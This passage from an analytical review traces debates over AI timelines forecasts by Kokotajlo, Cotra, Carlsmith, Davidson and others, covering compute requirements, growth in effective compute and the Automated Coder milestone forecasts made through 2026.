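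Kokotajlo replied that nothing in the essay singled out low requirements as unlikely. If anything, his arguments that 12 OOMs would be enough were nearly as strong for 11 or 10, so a reader they persuaded should also take probability from the top of the remaining range and give some of it to the bottom. The commenter agreed entirely, provided readers saw that the arguments carried over, but still expected +5 to +8 to gain more than +1 to +4. Kokotajlo conceded that nobody was completely ignorant about how the essay affected each possibility, but said this was true of almost any argument. The commenter conceded that the probability of low requirements should rise somewhat, though less than it would under full renormalizing. When Kokotajlo suggested a call, they still disagreed about how much it should rise.

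How much probability a reader should shift toward lower amounts of compute depends on which system persuades them. Someone might be convinced by OmegaStar because they think skills learned in short games transfer to long tasks. That is a reason to believe in short horizons, and Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis has a median of 10^31 FLOP, so this reader should add more probability at the low end than renormalizing would. Crystal Nights needs the whole budget and a great deal of ingenuity, so a reader who is sure of it but doubts the other four systems has learned very little about whether 10^29 FLOP would be enough.

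### The argument against a sharp peak

Kokotajlo had another argument, not in the essay, that does not depend on renormalizing. Suppose someone gives 80% to +12 OOMs or fewer but only 20% to +6 or fewer. The remaining 60 points must lie between +7 and +12, an average of 10 points per OOM. That leaves only 20 points for everything above +12, including the possibility that even rerunning evolution would fail. When Kokotajlo drew this distribution, it had a steep peak and a sharp drop after it. He asked why anyone should be so much more confident that the answer is 11 OOMs than that it is 13, given how little people know about either. In his view, a person at 80% for +12 should have at least 50% by +9 and about 25% by +6.

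The reviewer defended the steep drop in probability above +12 OOMs. If five such different projects all failed with 12 OOMs, something would have to be fundamentally wrong with scaling up current methods, and a thirteenth OOM would be unlikely to fix it. The reviewer found this reasoning a little weird and said it might be completely wrong. It supports a low probability above +12, but it doesn't justify putting so much probability just below. It also applies at lower levels of compute, since projects that had failed with 11 OOMs would be unlikely to succeed with one more.

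Kokotajlo's own distribution was flatter still, with about as much probability in the first six OOMs as in the next six. He assumed that +6 OOMs would arrive by 2030. On that assumption, an answer of 80% to Question Two leads to 13% by 2030 if the reader keeps the shape of Cotra's distribution, at least about 25% if the reader avoids a sharp peak, and about 40% if the reader shares Kokotajlo's view of the shape.

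### Carlsmith's distribution

Joe Carlsmith tested the argument from a position between Cotra's and Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo had reviewed Carlsmith's report on whether power-seeking AI systems could cause a catastrophe, and their discussion continued under *Reviews of "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?"*. The report is about APS systems, which have advanced capabilities, make plans and are strategically aware, meaning that they understand their own situation and how gaining power would change it. APS systems are defined by what they can do, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effects, so the percentages are not strictly comparable with Cotra's.

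Carlsmith objected to a rule he took from Kokotajlo's review, that anyone who gives an 80% chance that +12 OOMs would be enough should give at least a 40% chance that +6 would be. This seemed to require equal probability for every OOM from 1 to 12, which is a much stronger requirement than avoiding a spike at 12. Kokotajlo drew the least spiky distribution he could with 80% of the probability by +12, to show how steeply it still fell afterwards. Carlsmith then realized he had read the rule as applying to any percentage, and accepted something close to it for people who really were at 80%.

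Carlsmith was not one of them. He gave a 65% probability that +12 OOMs would be enough and 25% that +6 would be, or about 4 percentage points per OOM over the first six OOMs and 7 over the next six. Since 35% of his probability lies above +12, his distribution does not drop off sharply there. Kokotajlo agreed that someone with a lower answer to Question Two can give a relatively low probability to +6.

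Carlsmith's figures implied about a 20% chance of APS systems by 2030, compared with Kokotajlo's 50%. Kokotajlo thought the difference hardly mattered for practical decisions, but Carlsmith thought it might matter a good deal, especially to someone who believes that AI is more dangerous if it comes early. Carlsmith's 20% is twice what the shape of Cotra's distribution would give for a 65% chance that 12 orders of magnitude is enough, so he too expected lower requirements or faster growth than she did.

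They also discussed whether the same method would have misled forecasters in earlier decades. A forecaster in 1990 or 2010 could have imagined twelve more OOMs, found the result overwhelming and predicted transformative AI within a few years. Kokotajlo replied that such a forecaster would have had no scaling trends to extrapolate and would have seen compute growing much more slowly. Twelve OOMs take 60 to 120 years at one or two per decade, but only 20 to 24 years at the five or six he expected from the 2020s. He added that models were approaching the size of the human brain, which made the coming decade unusual regardless of the trends. He thought a very perceptive person might have begun to get short timelines from the method in 2015. He conceded that Neuromorph and Skunkworks did badly on this test, since people could have proposed them long before.

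The point about speed is the strongest of these because it does not depend on anyone's opinion of the five systems. It explains why the forecaster of 2010 would have named a distant date, but it does not show that their answer to Question Two would have been any good.

In a later comment under *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo estimated a median from Carlsmith's probabilities of 25% by +6 OOMs and 65% by +12. He guessed that it was about +10, or 3 × 10^33 FLOP. He entered this in an online model of AI takeoff, in which partly automated research speeds up further progress, and got a 50% chance of what he called the singularity by 2033. He marvelled that the small difference between Carlsmith's 65% and his own 80% to 90% could have such large effects.

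However, the date seems to be early mostly because of the takeoff model. Keeping the shape of Cotra's distribution but using an answer of 65% puts the median in the mid-2040s, where her original distribution reached 38%. Her hypotheses with medians of 3 × 10^33 FLOP or less have a combined weight of 35%, so that point is probably close to Kokotajlo's +10. The two calculations therefore start from roughly the same compute requirement, but their dates for meeting it are more than a decade apart. The early date is also hard to reconcile with Carlsmith's own forecast, which would have to rise from 20% in 2030 to 50% only three years later.

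## What the argument influenced and how it has fared

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She now gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Answering 80% or 90% to Question Two and keeping the shape of her original distribution gives almost the same median, but she did not use that method.

The first reason Ajeya Cotra gave for shortening her timelines was that she now set a lower bar for transformative AI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, including scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work in machine learning, because the resulting systems would soon produce others that could automate science. For example, if researchers would need another ten years to build an AI that could do science, automation that made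 their field ten times faster would cut that to one year.

The lower bar also weakened her case for long horizons, which rested on the need to master unfamiliar skills. She had seen little evidence that training a system to do this took less compute than she had assumed. But a system that writes code for AI research can stay close to what it practised in training, so it may not need this ability. She gave more weight to short horizons. She also added a hypothesis in which training takes about as much compute as scaling GPT-3 up to roughly the size of a brain, with a horizon of one subjective second instead of 32.

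Cotra's other reasons for shortening her timelines mattered less to her. She thought investment and partial automation would probably speed up research, deep learning had kept improving with scale, and some benchmarks had fallen faster than forecasters predicted. She had also underestimated, by nearly a factor of ten, how much compute a dollar bought in 2020. Companies had turned language models into useful products more slowly than she expected, which favored longer timelines.

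Cotra thanked Kokotajlo and Carl Shulman, among others, for discussions of what short-horizon training could look like. This is good evidence that talking to Kokotajlo helped change her view of horizons, but much weaker evidence that his essay did. They had different reasons for favouring short horizons. Kokotajlo expected skills learned on short tasks to carry over to long ones, while Cotra decided that the first transformative systems could be transformative without being able to do some of the long tasks. Still, her three leading reasons for revising her forecast all lower the amount of compute required, which is the part of the forecast he had told people to argue about.

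### The 2023 dialogue

Kokotajlo, who was by then working at OpenAI, and Cotra compared forecasts again in November 2023, joined by Ege Erdil of Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Habryka published their three-hour written discussion as *AI Timelines*. Asked when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely, Kokotajlo gave a median of 4 years, Cotra 13 and Erdil 40.

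Kokotajlo centred his distribution for training requirements a few OOMs below Cotra's. He had become less enthusiastic about comparisons with the human brain, and he expected most training to use short horizons, with a little long-horizon training at the end. He suggested 100 trillion examples of predicting the next moment, followed by at most 100 million tasks, each lasting a million seconds (about twelve days).

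By Cotra's formula, the short examples come to 10^14 subjective seconds if each prediction takes one second. The 10^8 long tasks, at 10^6 seconds each, also come to 10^14, so adding them only doubles the compute. If every example were a million seconds long, training would take a million times as much compute as the short examples alone. The disagreement about horizons could therefore change the compute estimate by up to six OOMs. It depends on whether 100 million long tasks are enough, and Kokotajlo offered intuitions but no experiment to show that they are.

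Cotra now agreed with the direction of both points. She named Kokotajlo and six others, including Shulman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, as people whose recorded views in 2020 had been more correct than hers about how people would build transformative AI (language models plus a lot of tinkering) and how fast progress would be. Her praise concerns views Kokotajlo held before he wrote the essay. She also qualified it, because in 2020 she had expected more powerful products by 2023 than had appeared.

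Kokotajlo admitted he was wrong about practical delays. He had assumed that at least one company would enthusiastically pursue the fastest route to advanced AI, which he now blamed on the planning fallacy and too much faith in efficient markets. He thought the mistake had made his forecast a few years too early but did not affect his estimate of the compute required. Cotra gave the delays more weight. She also thought that language models were still poor at learning from new information and handling unusual inputs, and that fixing this would take more scale and work than Kokotajlo expected.

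Kokotajlo also thought transformative AI would probably arrive while companies could still make training runs bigger just by buying more of the available chips, whereas Cotra thought it would probably arrive later. This is much the same disagreement as the one about how much probability belongs in the first six OOMs.

Erdil doubted the compute-based approach itself, giving only a 50% chance that such a model would capture most of what mattered. If he had been sure of it, he would have roughly agreed with Cotra, so most of the gap between her 13 years and his 40 is unrelated to Question Two.

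### A model that takes the requirement as given

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, extended Cotra's compute-based forecast. In his model, research speeds up because spending rises as AI becomes more useful and AI systems do a growing share of the work, whereas Cotra fixed the rates of progress in advance. These changes moved the median date for automating all cognitive work from 2053 to 2043, with Cotra's distribution of training requirements unchanged.

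Davidson thanked Kokotajlo for feedback and, in a forum post about the draft, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, credited him with writing most of the explanation of the framework. The model takes the compute requirement as an input, so it cannot be used to test whether that requirement is right. Davidson's median was 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Someone with that median would answer less than 50% to Question Two, so Kokotajlo rejected the default setting of the model he helped explain.

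The assumed training requirement makes a large difference. Davidson gave a 50% chance that AI would go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive work to all of it in under three years, and he would have given 70% if his median requirement had been 10^31. Kokotajlo tried 3 × 10^29, his median in 2021. He also doubled the returns to software research and shrank the gap between 20% and full automation from four OOMs to two. With these inputs, AI would automate 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and the singularity would come in mid-2028.

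### How fast compute and algorithms grew

By 2026 forecasters could compare the assumed growth rates with several years of data. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, concluded that Cotra's main mistake was underestimating algorithmic progress, not misjudging the compute requirement. She had expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times more efficient each year, while Epoch estimated 3.0 times. Physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year, so effective compute, which also counts algorithmic progress, grew about 10.7-fold. Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap between forecast and actual growth.

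Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition. Over seven years, the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, fell by a factor of 44, halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers cannot directly optimize for a task that nobody has yet achieved. Epoch's figure implies that the compute needed halves in under eight months. Alexander attributes the difference to matching AlexNet having become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while work at the frontier still had many. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

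Alexander took the growth figures from John Crox, who updated Davidson's model in 2025. Crox's own comparison is starker, with effective compute growing about 12-fold a year against an expected 2.5-fold. One reason for the difference may be that the expected rate changes over time. In a simple version of Davidson's model without automation, effective compute grows about fivefold a year at first, then slows to 2.5-fold once developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips.

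| Annual growth in effective compute | Time to grow by 12 OOMs | Date, starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× (expected, Crox) | 30 years | 2050 |
| 3.6× (expected, Astral Codex Ten) | 22 years | 2042 |
| 10.7× (actual, Astral Codex Ten) | 12 years | 2032 |
| 12× (actual, Crox) | 11 years | 2031 |

Since Cotra's median requirement was about 12 OOMs above GPT-3 and her median date was about 2050, 2.5-fold better summarizes the growth she expected over the whole period. The two estimates of actual growth nearly agree. Using either one moves her median date almost twenty years earlier without changing the compute requirement, while raising the answer to Question Two from 50% to 80% moved it about ten years earlier.

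### Whether Kokotajlo named the right crux

On these numbers, Kokotajlo picked the second most important parameter. Correcting Cotra's assumption about algorithmic progress would have moved her date much further than the change in hardware prices that Kokotajlo tried and set aside.

Faster growth in effective compute also makes the compute requirement less important to timelines. If two people's median estimates of the requirement differ by one OOM, their timelines differ by two and a half years when effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, but by less than a year when it grows 10.7-fold.

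Crox's update supports Kokotajlo more than Alexander's account suggests. Alexander wrote that putting Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model gives 2030, but Crox had also changed the amount of compute required for full automation. He guessed that the systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks and had used about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. Given Davidson's estimates of how much harder the remaining tasks are, full automation would then take about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, almost four OOMs below the original 10^36. The new growth rates alone moved Crox's date from 2040 to late 2034. The new compute requirement alone moved it to 2032, and the two together moved it to late 2028. His 2030 figure was an average over several scenarios.

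The requirement therefore affected the result of that calculation more than growth did, though it rests on weaker evidence. Epoch can measure growth from records of training runs, whereas Crox acknowledged that his 2.5% was hard to ground in data. Nobody can observe Cotra's original quantity either, because nobody has trained a model at today's scale with only 2020's methods. If a system does better than expected, a forecaster can credit better algorithms or conclude that the task needed less compute all along.

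Kokotajlo had taken algorithms into account. When people asked about his timelines, he used to say that the requirement should be lower than Cotra thought and that he worried it might fall faster than she projected. In a LessWrong comment in December 2025, he recalled adjusting each parameter in her spreadsheet to what he thought was more correct and getting a median of around 2030. This helps explain how he reached 50% by 2030 when the redistribution calculation gives only 14%. Another commenter suspected that he had started with the date and then looked for parameters to match. Kokotajlo replied that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, but he agreed that intuition is central to how he uses such models.

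### How much of the distance is behind us

About six and a half years separate GPT-3 from the end of 2026. If the physical compute in the largest training runs grows 3.6-fold a year, it would increase by 3.6 OOMs over that period. Crox used a rate of four- to fivefold a year, which gives 3.9 to 4.5 OOMs. At these rates, the largest runs would use between 10^27 and 10^28 FLOP, so growth in raw compute would cover about a third of the 12 OOMs in Kokotajlo's thought experiment.

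Effective compute is the fairer comparison, because Question Two concerns the methods of 2020. Growth of 10.7- to 12-fold a year since GPT-3 comes to about 7 OOMs. Adding two years of growth to Crox's estimate of 10^27 for late 2024 gives about 5.6. Roughly half of the 12 OOMs have therefore been covered, and at the same pace the rest would take five to six and a half years. Both estimates may be low for 2026. One forecaster at the AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo now works, mentioned rumours that improvements in pretraining, the stage in which models learn to predict text, could raise the year's progress above trend.

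The result is mixed for Kokotajlo. He assumed that +6 OOMs would arrive by 2030, and they seem to have arrived around 2026. But these estimates put today's largest runs between about 10^29 and 3 × 10^30 FLOP of effective compute. That range includes his 2021 median requirement, yet world economic growth has not jumped towards 30% a year. This counts only somewhat against the lower half of his distribution, because researchers need years to learn how to use a given amount of compute, and economic effects take longer still.

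### Agents and Amp(GPT-7)

Of the five imagined systems, today's AI most resembles Amp(GPT-7). Current agents plan, keep notes and delegate much as its bureaucracies were meant to. But developers mostly skipped the evolutionary search and instead trained the models directly to use tools and work through long tasks.

Today's models also needed far less compute than GPT-7, which would have taken 6 × 10^34 FLOP to train, roughly ten million times more than the largest runs of 2026. Even after adjusting for six years of better algorithms, the difference is a factor of at least 20,000. The reviewer complained that a small Amp was already affordable and that nobody knew what it could do. Today's models provide part of the answer, since small versions have proved very useful with better training.

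It is harder to establish how useful agents are, even in programming, where they are strongest. The AI Futures Project collected several estimates of how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 estimated a fourfold speed-up on average. A study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo himself estimated a twofold speed-up. Doubling programming speed is a large effect for such a new technology, but it is far short of what he meant by transformative.

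### Kokotajlo's forecasts since 2025

In 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. They have since estimated that actual progress is running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. They now forecast the arrival of the Automated Coder, a narrower milestone than transformative AI. An AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using such a system for programming. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's next update, in mid-2026, moved its forecasts slightly earlier again, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

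The model behind these dates still has a compute requirement, but the forecasters don't derive it from brains or imagined projects. They first set it using METR's measurements of time horizon, the time skilled people need for tasks that AI can complete with a given reliability. They extended the trend to the task length they thought an Automated Coder should manage, and took the effective compute at that point as the requirement.

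The AI Futures Project explained that this had two weaknesses. Nobody knew what length of task was long enough, or whether any finite length was. People also disagreed about how sharply the trend would bend upwards as effective compute grew, which could change the date enormously. The group therefore added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on the leading AI company's revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. It gives the most weight to the speed-up.

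A simplified version of that method needs only three of Kokotajlo's estimates: the speed-up is 2× today, its excess over 1× doubles every five months, and an Automated Coder would provide a 20× speed-up. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-2026, that would put the Automated Coder's arrival in spring 2028.

All three methods produced similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if different people had chosen the inputs, and the group conceded that it might have unconsciously favoured its existing views. One of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought the model understated the uncertainty and lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.
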